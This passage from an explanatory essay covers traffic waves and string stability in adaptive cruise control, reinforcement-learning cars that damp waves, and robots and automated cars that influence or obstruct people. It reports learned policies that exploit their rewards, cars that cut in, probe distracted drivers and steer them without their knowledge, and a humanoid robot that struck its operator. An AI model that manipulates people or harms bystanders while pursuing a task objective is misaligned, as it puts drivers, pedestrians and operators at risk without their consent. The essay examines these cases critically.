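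*G*² = (*ks*² + *kv*²·*ω*²) ÷ ((*ks* − *ω*²)² + (*kv* + *ks*·*T*)²·*ω*²)

The ripple does not grow if *G* is at most 1, which means that the bottom of the fraction must be at least as large as the top. Subtracting the top from the bottom leaves

*ω*²·(*ω*² + 2·*kv*·*ks*·*T* + *ks*²·*T*² − 2·*ks*) ≥ 0

Slow ripples are the hardest to satisfy, because *ω*² is then close to zero and contributes almost nothing inside the bracket. Dropping it and dividing by *ks* gives the condition for string stability:

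2·*kv*·*T* + *ks*·*T*² ≥ 2

With *kv* = 0.5, *ks* = 0.1 and a time gap of 1.2 seconds, the sum is 1.2 + 0.14 = 1.34, which is too small to keep ripples from growing. The worst ripple, which repeats about every 40 seconds, grows by about 3 percent at each car. No passenger would notice that, but the ripple nearly doubles over 20 cars and becomes five times as large over 50. With a time gap of 2 seconds, the sum is 2.4 and the same ripple shrinks by about 5 percent at each car. In both cases, each car by itself settles at the right speed and distance.

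When the car ahead slows, the follower reacts late, gets too close, and has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while to restore its gap. The next car then has to respond to that extra slowing. The time gap matters because it determines how much less room the follower needs at the lower speed. With a two-second time gap, a slowdown of one metre per second shortens the controller's target distance by two metres, so the car has less distance to recover.

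With these gains, a time gap of about 1.7 seconds just meets the condition, but longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 30 metres per second, if each car and its standstill gap take up seven metres, a lane in steady flow can carry about 2,500 cars an hour with gaps of 1.2 seconds, but only about 1,850 with gaps of 1.7. Engineers could instead keep the shorter gap and raise *kv* to about 0.8, but the car would react more sharply to every small change in the speed of the car ahead and to errors in its own measurements. Real sensors also add a delay, which makes the condition harder to meet.

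### Cars on sale in 2018

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers and found that none had a string-stable system. In most of the tests, one car followed another with its adaptive cruise control on while the car in front changed speed on a set schedule. GPS receivers recorded speeds and spacing over more than 1,200 miles of driving. The researchers had no access to the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a model of the kind described above, with a sensor delay added, to each car's behaviour at its closest and widest gap settings.

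The table shows the sum in the string stability condition, calculated from their fitted values without the delay. A car would need a sum of at least 2 to be string stable.

| Car | Sum at the closest setting | Sum at the widest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A, full-size sedan | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| B, compact sedan | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| C, hybrid hatchback | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| D, compact SUV | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| E, compact SUV | 0.44 | 0.68 |
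| F, mid-size SUV | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| G, full-size SUV | 0.30 | 0.60 |

None of the cars comes close. A wider gap helps all of them, but the gains are so low that even a gap of about two seconds is not enough.

The researchers then checked the result with a real line of cars. Seven copies of car A followed a lead car at 50 mph, all on the closest setting, and the lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before it. The last slowed by 25 mph, to below the 25 mph minimum for its cruise control, and the system returned control to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph over seven cars, an average of about 23 percent per car, which is far more than in the worked example. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph, so it underestimated the instability.

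A string-unstable car amplifies only some disturbances. In the worked example, ripples that repeat more often than about every 25 seconds die out even with the short gap. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that the cruise control in a 2015 luxury electric car was also string unstable but could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

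The results from the seven cars contradict the hope that the cruise control already on sale would prevent phantom jams, but they don't show that it makes traffic worse. The drivers on the Japanese track were string unstable too, and the team that tested the cars cautions that commercial systems may still amplify disturbances less than people do, though it did not run that comparison.

### One car that damps a wave

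If following too eagerly creates waves, a car that follows less eagerly might remove them. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the ring experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle. One car, a modified Ford Escape, could control its own speed while a person steered. The researchers told the other drivers to close any gap that opened in front of them, so that none of them would smooth the traffic by accident.

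The controlled car was meant to drive at the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped away. When that car braked for the wave, the gap shrank, but the controlled car didn't have to stop, so the drivers behind it had less to react to.

The researchers tried three versions. In experiment A, software held a target speed that people outside the car had chosen, slowing only when safety required. In experiment B, a trained human driver did much the same by watching the speedometer. In experiment C, the software estimated the average speed from the car's last 38 seconds of driving, without outside help. The table compares traffic during the wave with the best period under control.

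| | A: software, speed set from outside | B: trained driver | C: software on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel use | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Excessive braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

The results for A depended on choosing the right target speed. At 7.5 metres per second, the wave almost vanished. When the researchers raised the target to 8, slightly faster than the traffic could go, the wave came back. It faded when they lowered the target again and returned when the human driver took over.

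These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they compare the best controlled period with traffic at its worst. In C, the cars used 20.9 litres per 100 km under control, less than the 29.0 during the wave but more than the 17.7 before the wave formed. A single-lane ring also has no lane changes, whereas on a motorway another driver may move into the gap that absorbs the wave. Still, the trained driver's success suggests that the benefit comes from the way of driving and doesn't require sophisticated software.

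One car can offset many others because the effects of successive cars on a ripple multiply. In the worked example, 20 cars together multiply a slow ripple by about 1.9. If one more car passes on only half of what reaches it, the ripple is multiplied by about 0.95 around the whole circle and dies out. Wu, Bayen and Mehta use string stability in this way in *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles* to study how a small number of automated cars could stabilise a lane of human drivers.

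On an open road, the ripple does not return to the controlled car. It grows again in the cars behind and, in the same example, regains its original size after about 22 of them. If each car amplified it by 23 percent, as in the test of car A, it would regain that size after only three or four cars. A motorway would therefore need controlled cars at regular intervals.

### Wave damping that nobody programmed

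People designed the driving strategy in the Arizona experiments, but Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, used reinforcement learning to find one in a simulation of 22 cars on a ring. A standard mathematical model of human driving controlled 21 of the cars. The learned strategy controlled the remaining car, using only its speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. The reward increased with the average speed of all 22 cars and included a penalty for hard acceleration, but it had no term for traffic waves.

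The learned policy removed the waves. On a 260-metre ring it brought traffic close to 4.82 metres per second, the speed that perfectly even traffic would reach, while traffic with the Arizona software from experiment A reached 4.15. The policy also worked at traffic densities that were not part of its training. One of the successful policies was a small neural network with two layers of three units each.

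When several cars on the ring were automated, they learned to drive close together as a platoon, which left more room for the other cars. With 11 of the 22 cars automated, the average speed rose by 27 percent. On a figure-eight track with a crossing in the middle, one automated car among 14 raised the average speed by 57 percent. According to *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), that car used patterns in how people drive to space the vehicles efficiently, so that they no longer had to queue at the crossing. When all the cars were automated, they learned to weave through the crossing.

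Some of these results are less surprising than others, because engineers already knew that damping waves and driving in platoons could raise speeds. Wu and colleagues point out that the learned behaviours match ones people had previously designed. The spacing at the crossing is a better example of emergent behaviour, because it appears only when the reward and the model of the human driver are run together.

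The freedom to find any strategy that earns reward is a problem on a real road. The simulated drivers had fixed habits, and the learned policies left larger gaps than the hand-designed ones. The larger gaps did no harm on a single lane, but Wu and colleagues note that on a road with several lanes, smaller gaps would discourage opportunistic lane changes. Weaving through a crossing at speed is an efficient way to earn a reward for speed, but it would alarm a pedestrian. The reward did not account for pedestrians or for drivers who might swerve.

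### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, members of the Arizona and simulation teams tested the idea in traffic on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes how they drove 100 cars in the morning rush hour for five days, with people steering and software controlling the speed. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic on that stretch.

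*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central server combined speeds from the test cars with commercial traffic data, which was about three minutes old, and sent each car a target speed. Software in the car then determined how to follow it. On the Toyotas, this software could set the acceleration directly. On the Nissans and Cadillacs, it could only change the factory cruise control's speed and gap settings, by electronically simulating presses of the steering wheel buttons.

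For the button-pressing cars the team trained a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy received the car's speed, the target, the current settings and a signal for whether there was a car within about 80 metres. It did not know how far away that car was. In simplified form, the reward at each moment was

1 − *c*₁·(acceleration)² − *c*₂·(speed − target)² − *c*₃·(average fuel use) − *c*₄·(1 if the gap is too small or too large)

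The coefficients *c*₁ to *c*₄ set the weight of each penalty. The last term discouraged the oversized gaps that earlier policies had learned to leave.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained their controller in simulation. An automated car and a line of modelled human drivers followed a lead car, which replayed speeds recorded by a real driver on the same interstate. For evaluation, they placed 24 modelled drivers behind each automated car. Both training and evaluation used a single lane, so again nobody could cut in.

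On the road, the team limited the speeds the learned policy could request to between 20 and 73 mph, and to no more than 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's recent average. The factory cruise control still kept the distance to the car ahead. A poor decision by the policy could therefore make the car drive too slowly or irritate the driver behind, but it could not make the car close in on the one ahead. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

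Before the test, the team simulated combinations of two central planners and 12 in-car controllers in stop-and-go traffic, at a bottleneck and in free flow. But Lee and colleagues wrote that they might not fully understand the road, or their ability to control it, until testing began, and that they could see the effect only at nearly full scale. Any fleet effect poses this difficulty, since researchers may learn nothing about a hundred cars from testing ten. The team designed the software so that they could swap controllers overnight, using data less than 24 hours old.

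Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, isolated the effect of a single automated car on dense four-lane traffic. The car used a hand-designed controller to drive differently from the traffic around it in one of the lanes. It reduced both the oscillations over time and the differences in speed among vehicles, which the researchers could measure because roadside cameras monitored every vehicle on that stretch.

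*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15 to 20 percent in traffic near the 100 controlled cars, along with a trend towards less variation in speed and acceleration. The savings do not apply to the whole motorway. The researchers estimated them from camera footage and a model of fuel use, and traffic varies enough from one morning to the next to make any comparison uncertain. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would make for steadier driving.

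The surrounding drivers did not know about the experiment. Its effect on them was probably mild and mostly pleasant, but they had not agreed to let a research team influence their commute. The experiment aimed to steady the traffic as a whole, unlike driving strategies that target individual people.

### Crashes further back and who answers for them

Most of this research measures flow and fuel, but waves also matter for safety. In the eight-car test, the driver of the last car regained control at the end of the hardest braking in the line. Drivers in that test had radio warnings from the support team, which an ordinary commuter would not have. In some of the simulations by Gunter and colleagues, the gap between two cars fell to zero. They warn that real cars would not necessarily collide, because the model left out emergency braking. Still, the result means that a small slowdown can use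 up the whole safety margin of a car further back.

Smoother traffic should reduce that danger. In Arizona, excessive braking fell from 8.58 events per car per kilometre to 0.12 in the best case, which is consistent with this. But fewer braking events do not necessarily mean fewer crashes, and a controlled car that leaves a large gap ahead could lead more drivers to change lanes into it, which carries its own risk.

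Ordinary crash statistics poorly measure whether cars cause crashes by amplifying traffic waves. If a car amplifies a wave and two others collide a dozen places behind it, the first car is not in the police report, and its manufacturer's safety record is unaffected. The crash rates that robotaxi companies report also omit crashes their cars cause in this way.

Responsibility is hard to assign after such a crash, since every driver and every controller may have done what it was supposed to do. It is easier to assign in advance because string instability, though a systemic failure, is predictable. Engineers can calculate it from two gains, a time gap and a delay, all of which they can measure with two cars on a straight road. A manufacturer could therefore find out whether its cruise control amplifies waves before selling any cars. A regulator could limit amplification for each model, much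 as regulators limit exhaust emissions even though a city's pollution comes from many cars together.

Without such a limit, manufacturers have little reason to act. The owner of a string-stable car accepts a wider gap or a more reactive ride, while most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind. Lee and colleagues observe that commercial systems mainly serve safety and the driver's comfort. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) raises the more hopeful possibility that collective benefits can emerge among learning cars that each pursue their own interest. This must depend on what the cars are rewarded for, since saving fuel favours smooth driving but never letting anyone cut in does not.

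Roadside controls are an alternative that requires nothing from car makers. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) compares variable speed limits, which slow all the traffic approaching a jam, with jam-absorption driving, in which a car slows early and reaches the jam as it clears. Variable speed limits need signs and gantries, and drivers have to obey the limits. Jam-absorption driving needs only a few participating cars, but it depends on timely information about the jam. If commercial traffic data is three minutes old, the wave may already have moved a kilometre.

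The findings on commercial cruise control come from cars from 2018 and earlier, and may not apply to those sold in 2026. Still, a longer gap alone would not have made the cars string stable. The newer cars on Interstate 24, from model years 2020 to 2023, offered gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. Even a car that combined the highest *kv* and the highest *ks* found in the 2018 models would have a sum of only about 1.6 at the two-second setting, before allowing for delay. Newer systems are string stable only if their makers have also made them respond more strongly.

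## A car that learned to influence other drivers, and people who give way to robots

The wave-damping cars on Interstate 24 influenced traffic as a whole. Robots and automated vehicles also influence individual people, who brake, step aside or hurry past depending on what the machine does. A machine tends to stop too often if engineers leave these responses out of its predictions, but including them may lead it to find ways of making people move.

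### The freezing robot problem

A robot crossing a busy room typically predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids everyone. In a dense crowd it may find no such path, so it stops or takes a detour where a person would have walked through. The roboticists Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is heading. Many engineers tried to predict each person more precisely because uncertainty looks like the cause. If, for example, the robot's possible error about a person's position grows by 30 centimetres to each side for every second it looks ahead, then after three seconds someone half a metre wide could be anywhere in a band 2.3 metres wide. A few such bands fill a room.

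His example is a group walking shoulder to shoulder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three people, each 50 centimetres wide, walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced across it, they leave four gaps of 42.5 centimetres. The robot is 50 centimetres wide and keeps 20 centimetres clear on each side, so it needs a gap of 90 centimetres, and even a perfect prediction of the walkers' course would not give it one. If the middle person moves 25 centimetres to the left and the person on the right moves 25 centimetres towards the wall, the gap between them widens to 92.5 centimetres. People make such adjustments for one another all the time, but the robot does not expect them because it predicts what people would do if it were not there.

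Trautman's remedy was to predict everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's own. His software gives a low probability to any combination in which two paths come too close. The likely combinations then include some in which the walkers edge apart and the robot goes between them. The robot follows the path predicted for it in one of these.

He tested this in 488 runs at a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology during busy mealtimes, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and in one run a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. A simpler planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

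Stopping also changed how the diners behaved, so a robot that stops because a crowd is dense can make the crowd denser. In a Caltech article about the project, Trautman said that people generally ignored the robot while it moved with purpose. Once it paused, some began to harass it, a crowd might gather, and then it couldn't set off again. Sometimes people even tried to force it into a corner.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), a later method, relies less on people's cooperation. It predicts where a robot might freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot round that zone before it gets there. The paper reports over 80 percent less freezing than with earlier methods in difficult scenarios. However, the robot may pass up gaps that people would have opened for it.

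### Choosing an action by predicting the response

Automated cars have a similar problem when they merge into traffic. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016) that a car will be defensive and hard to read if it predicts other drivers' paths and then plans to stay out of their way. Their car instead predicts how a driver would respond to each action it could take, and uses those predictions to choose one.

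To make that prediction, the software needs a model of what drivers want. The researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to other cars and the edges of the road.

Let *x* be the starting situation, *r* the automated car's planned actions and *h* the person's actions over the next few moments. *P*(*x*, *r*, *h*) is the person's reward and *C*(*x*, *r*, *h*) is the car's. The software first works out the person's best response to a given plan:

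*ĥ*(*r*) = the *h* that maximises *P*(*x*, *r*, *h*)

It then chooses the plan that gives the car the highest reward once the person has responded:

*r̂* = the *r* that maximises *C*(*x*, *r*, *ĥ*(*r*))

One optimisation sits inside the other, because the software has to solve the person's problem again for every plan it considers. To do this quickly, it calculates how the car's reward changes with a small change of plan:

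d*C*/d*r* = ∂*C*/∂*r* + (∂*C*/∂*h*)·(d*ĥ*/d*r*)

The first term is the direct effect of the change, and the second is the effect that comes through the person's response. A car that treats people as moving obstacles in effect sets d*ĥ*/d*r* to zero. The software obtains that factor from the fact that ∂*P*/∂*h* is zero at the person's best response. Differentiating this condition gives, for a single action,

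d*ĥ*/d*r* = −(∂²*P*/∂*h*∂*r*) ÷ (∂²*P*/∂*h*²)

The car carries out only the first step of its plan and then calculates a new one. The method also assumes that the person can foresee the car's plan over this short period and takes it as fixed. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, in which the car is always the leader.

An example with invented rewards shows the difference the prediction makes. An automated car plans to change lanes near a driver, who can brake or hold speed.

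| Car's action | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in ahead | Car 10, driver −2 | Car −100, driver −50 |
| Merge behind | Car 4, driver −2 | Car 4, driver 0 |

If the software assumes that the driver will hold speed regardless, cutting in scores −100 and the car merges behind. If it predicts the driver's response, it calculates that the driver will brake, because braking scores −2 for the driver and not braking scores −50. Cutting in then scores 10, and the car merges ahead. A research poster by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts the same two behaviours, with a conservative car merging behind and another merging ahead because it predicts that the person will brake.

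### What the car did and how real drivers responded

The researchers gave the car three tasks in simulation, each with a reward that included affecting a human driver in a particular way. When rewarded for slowing the driver down, the car moved in front of them. To make a driver behind it go left or right, it straddled two lanes and left the third open. At a four-way stop, where it was rewarded for getting the driver to go first, it backed up slightly, and the driver went.

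The researchers had specified the effects they wanted the car to have on the driver, but they had not programmed it to cut in or back up to achieve them. The backing up is more surprising because it resembles a courteous gesture, although the software contained no model of communication. Tests in which the reward had no term for the person's behaviour provide stronger evidence of emergent influence. When the car's task was just to reach its destination quickly, it also cut in ahead of the person, because a driver who brakes makes room.

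*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes a test of the three tasks with ten licensed drivers, eight men and two women, in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs, the automated car was rewarded only for avoiding collisions and driving fast. In the other runs, it was also rewarded for having the desired effect on the human driver.

The drivers went slower when the car was trying to slow them, whereas in the control runs they kept speeding up. They moved left or right, depending on which the car's reward favoured, and more of them crossed the junction first when the car backed up. All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The drivers did not behave exactly as the model predicted, but even with a rough model the car could influence them in the intended direction.

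A test of ten people in a simple simulator can show that the effect exists, but it gives little indication of how strong the effect would be on a road, where a crash has real consequences. Each test involved only one human driver, which Sadigh considers an even bigger limitation than the simulator, because it isn't clear how to model several people who also respond to one another. The study was also too short to show whether commuters would keep braking if automated cars cut in front of them every morning.

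### When the model of the driver is wrong

In the merging example, the car relies on the driver seeing it. Suppose a fraction *p* of drivers are looking at their phones and hold their speed. Cutting in then has an expected reward of

10·(1 − *p*) − 100·*p* = 10 − 110·*p*

which is higher than the 4 for merging behind only if *p* is below about 5.5 percent. If more than one driver in 18 is distracted, the car should merge behind. A model built from attentive drivers would miss this.

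One way to deal with the problem is to find out what kind of driver is in the other car, so Sadigh added a reward for reducing the software's uncertainty about this. If the software starts with an estimate of 50 percent that a driver is attentive and ends at 90 percent, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. The researchers again did not script how the car should do this. In simulation, it learned to edge into the driver's lane or brake slightly in front of them, because attentive and distracted people react differently to that.

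Eight people then drove the simulator, paying attention in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. The software identified whether they were paying attention more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. The car usually completed a manoeuvre only with attentive drivers and retreated from distracted ones. But Sadigh reports that the basic reward, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, was not good enough, because the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it. A driver who fails to react to probing gives the car the most useful information but is also the one it is most likely to hit.

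In one probe, the car slowed and shifted away from a driver to find out whether they wanted to merge into its lane. This made room, so the driver merged sooner, although the car had no reward for helping.

Sadigh also asked how small an error in the model could cause a crash. If the learned reward *P* is never more than *δ* away from the person's true reward, the person may do anything that scores within 2*δ* of the best response under the learned model. The margin is 2*δ* because the model may undervalue the dangerous action by *δ* and overvalue the expected one by *δ*. The software searches these actions for the one worst for the automated car.

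In a lane change, the car remained safe until *δ* reached 0.11. At an intersection the limit was only 0.025, and at 0.05 the two cars collided. The units are arbitrary, so these limits have to be compared with the size of real errors. To estimate that size, Sadigh asked a person to choose between pairs of trajectories 100 times and used the answers to set *δ* at 0.1. That value is just within the limit for the lane change but four times the limit for the intersection manoeuvre. The search finds the worst case without giving its probability, but it shows that a plan can look safe under a nearly correct model and still be unsafe.

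### Pedestrians who learn that cars yield

The driver in Sadigh's work responds to one manoeuvre at a time. People also learn over many encounters, and this can put the machine at a disadvantage. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed crossings as a game of chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). A pedestrian and a driver would each prefer to go first, but both would much rather give way than collide. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, who might be drunk, distracted or reckless, but they don't have that reason to wait for an automated car that always yields.

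The pedestrian's choice comes down to a simple comparison. If crossing at once is worth *b*, being hit costs *k*, and the car fails to yield with probability *q*, then stepping out pays when

*b* > *q*·*k*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting to cross. If one human driver in 1,000 fails to yield, the expected harm from stepping out equals ten waits, so the pedestrian stays on the kerb. If one automated car in 100,000 fails to yield, the expected harm is only a tenth of a wait, so the car's better safety record gives the pedestrian a reason to step out in front of it.

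Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity around such cars. This might help make cities friendlier to pedestrians, but it would also slow the cars in urban traffic and might put customers off them. His conclusion comes from a model of people's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a count of what they do after years of living with robotaxis.

Stepping out in front of an automated car is also dangerous when the car is too close to stop. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 13 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly, so it will hit someone who steps out ten metres ahead, however cautious its software. A pedestrian who has got used to automated cars may also not notice that the next one has a human driver.

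### Making way at an airport

People can take advantage of a car that yields. With slower robots, people often do the yielding, which is easy to overlook. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, recorded six hours of video of two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided collisions, and passengers did much of the adjusting needed to get past them.

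In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child were walking across a hall when a robot stopped in their path. It would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. Both groups stopped too, unsure whether the robot was letting them through. After a few seconds they walked round it on either side, and the robot started moving again, towards the mother and child. The mother pulled her child along almost at a run to get past.

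A person who stops to let someone pass usually shows it with a glance or a step back. When a robot stops, people can't tell whether it is yielding, stuck or about to set off. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier work on self-driving cars that is unrelated to the halting problem in computer science.

Another robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. The man in front stepped forward and the women behind him moved back. Trautman's software relies on this kind of cooperation, but this robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. One of the women widened the gap further. The robot then turned away without using it and went round the queue on the far side, where a third person had to move for it.

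A robot drove between a couple and their luggage outside a toilet, and they had to snatch the bags out of its way. A robot also got stuck at a gate among passengers leaving a plane until a cleaning supervisor drove it off by hand. The cleaners also had to position the robots, watch them and sort out their problems. Brown and colleagues conclude that the robots saved some time but made looking after the machines part of the cleaners' job.

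The researchers chose the clips because they were revealing, so the video can't show how often problems occurred per hour. Most delays lasted only seconds, but the robots' good collision record depended partly on people moving out of their way.

### Delivery robots and people who cannot step aside

Delivery robots on pavements rely on similar help. Brown and colleagues cite field studies from several countries in which passers-by cleared a way for the robots. In Tallinn, people freed robots stuck in snow, and one explanation is that the machines look cute. People help voluntarily and sometimes cheerfully, but they are doing unpaid work for a delivery company and are not its customers.

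Not everyone can give way to a robot. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a road when, by her account, a delivery robot blocked the kerb ramp she needed, leaving her in the road as the lights were about to change. A person on foot could have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot.

On a ramp 1.2 metres wide, a robot 55 centimetres wide leaves a gap of at most 65 centimetres. Most people can walk through that, but many wheelchairs are too wide. Waiting at the edge of a road before crossing is ordinary caution for the robot, and where it waits makes no difference to most passers-by.

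Any method that plans around people's cooperation has this weakness. In the corridor example, the robot gets through because two people each move 25 centimetres. A person who is blind, uses crutches or is steering a pushchair may not be able to move aside in time, and software trained on typical pedestrians will overestimate how readily they can. More assertive planning would make this error more dangerous, while a robot that freezes could still block the ramp. The robot needs a rule about where it may stand, and better prediction of pedestrians would not provide one.

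### Timid and assertive driving

Robotaxi companies face the same choice at higher speeds. Waymo's early cars had a reputation for excessive caution, and in 2025 the company made them more assertive because passive cars were disrupting traffic. The argument for this is about safety as well as business, since a car that hesitates at a junction confuses the drivers around it, and one that waits for a perfect gap may hold up traffic in a merging lane.

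Regulators have started to look at the opposite error. In 2026, US federal regulators investigated Avride, a developer of robotaxis and delivery robots, for what they called "inappropriate assertiveness". The term implies that some assertiveness is appropriate, but doesn't specify how much.

One possible measure is how hard a manoeuvre forces another driver to brake. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second merges 15 metres ahead of one travelling at 30. The gap shrinks by five metres every second until the driver behind reacts. The deceleration then needed to avoid contact is the speed difference squared divided by twice the remaining gap.

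| Driver's reaction time | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 metres | 1.25 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 5 metres | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 seconds | 2.5 metres | 5 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | None | Collision |

An attentive driver would hardly notice this merge, but one who looked up only after three seconds would already have hit the car. A regulator that judged assertiveness by outcomes would therefore see many smooth merges and an occasional crash, and the driver who failed to brake might be blamed in the crash report. With a limit based on a slow reaction, the regulator would catch the problem earlier, but there would be more waiting.

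The right amount of assertiveness also depends on the situation. It is sensible for a car to edge round a stopped delivery van, but not round a police car running a traffic break. Passengers' preferences are an unreliable guide. In a simulator study, people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, but believed they had picked their own style. People outside the car also bear much of the risk, but don't get to choose how it drives.

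Robots can also pull aside for people instead of stopping or pushing through. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, had 56 people escape from a virtual hotel along a corridor 2.2 metres wide that contained four robots. Participants ranked the robots' behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Robots that pulled over to the side, or into a niche if there was one, got an average rank of 1.29. Robots that left along the edge of the corridor averaged 2.25. Robots that froze, which is the industry's default, averaged 2.91, and those that drove down the middle by the shortest route came last at 3.55.

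Each participant played a game alone with the robots, and all were between 18 and 34, so the ranking may not hold for a crowd in a real fire. Still, it fits the airport video, where people had more trouble with robots that stood in their way than with robots that kept clear. People also judged the robots by what they could have done. In corridors with niches, participants felt more delayed by robots that drove past the niches, even when the robots did not obstruct them.

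### Influencing people without their knowledge

Sadigh argues for designing automated cars to influence human drivers because they do so anyway. Human drivers constantly signal to each other through movements such as edging into a lane. When an automated car does this, it slows the drivers in that lane whether or not its software predicts the effect, so ignoring the influence only makes its effects accidental. Her paper *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* extends the argument to whole road networks, where automated cars could take longer routes to relieve congestion and lead human drivers to choose better routes. In her group's simulations, the average delay in the best case with these altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst case where everyone chose routes selfishly.

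*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* describes a 2023 simulation in which an automated car tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff of 23 metres per second (about 51 mph), the car heads for the widest gap in the next lane and slows down to block the driver, who then changes lanes there. This kind of influence can be benign, since the driver gets a faster lane and a safe place to enter it. It can also be presumptuous, because someone else chose the cutoff and the driver probably thinks the car in front is just slow.

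Human drivers manipulate one another too, so an objection to fleets doing it can't rest on secrecy alone. A fleet could do it on a larger scale and learn more from it, because one company could test a tactic on thousands of drivers, keep whatever works and install it in every car overnight. If the cars are rewarded for shorter journeys, the company will keep the tactics that save its own passengers time, without counting the harm to everyone else. The people affected have no practical way to refuse except to stay off the road.

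Whether a car's influence on a person is defensible depends largely on whether the person can decline. A driver who sees a car back up at a four-way stop can go first or wait, and loses little either way, but a driver who gets cut off has to brake or crash. Damping traffic waves is easier to defend than cutting in because it singles nobody out. Probing a distracted driver is harder to defend because it puts that person at risk to improve the car's estimate of their attentiveness, even if the estimate later prevents a crash.

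Engineers can design a car to take into account the losses it causes other drivers. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argue that cars should be courteous as well as safe and efficient. They also found that courtesy helps explain how people drive. In the merging example, the other driver loses 2 by braking. If the car subtracts *λ* times that loss from its own reward, cutting in scores 10 − 2*λ*, which is less than the 4 for merging behind if *λ* is greater than 3.

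Someone still has to choose *λ*, the weight on courtesy, and a company competing on journey times has a reason to keep it low. The courtesy term also uses the same model of the person as the rest of the plan. If that model assumes that stepping off a kerb takes almost no effort, a robot with a courtesy term will still block a ramp that someone in a wheelchair needs.

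## Humanoid robots that struck people nearby

People can get out of a robot's way only if they can tell where it will move next, which is hard when a humanoid has just fallen. A video from early 2026 shows a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, losing its balance during a show in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to stop it from falling. According to Futurism, the robot hit the ground thrashing its limbs in all directions and struck him in the nose, making it bleed.

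Eren Chen, who says he works for the rival robot maker Booster Robotics, posted the footage on 18 February. He wrote that Unitree trains its robots by reinforcement learning "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that the robot kicked the man while trying to get up. Chen may have a commercial interest in faulting Unitree, and he gave no internal data from the robot. Unitree does not seem to have replied publicly, and no independent test of the robot's software is known. Futurism thought his explanation had merit, because G1s in other videos often thrash after a fall.

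The video also fits other explanations. The software that keeps a robot upright relies on the robot's feet pushing against the ground. If the software keeps running after a fall, its corrections no longer work, and it may respond with larger ones. Something like this may have happened to Unitree's larger H1 during a test in 2025. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), a machine-written summary of news reports, attributes the robot's violent movements to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance it.

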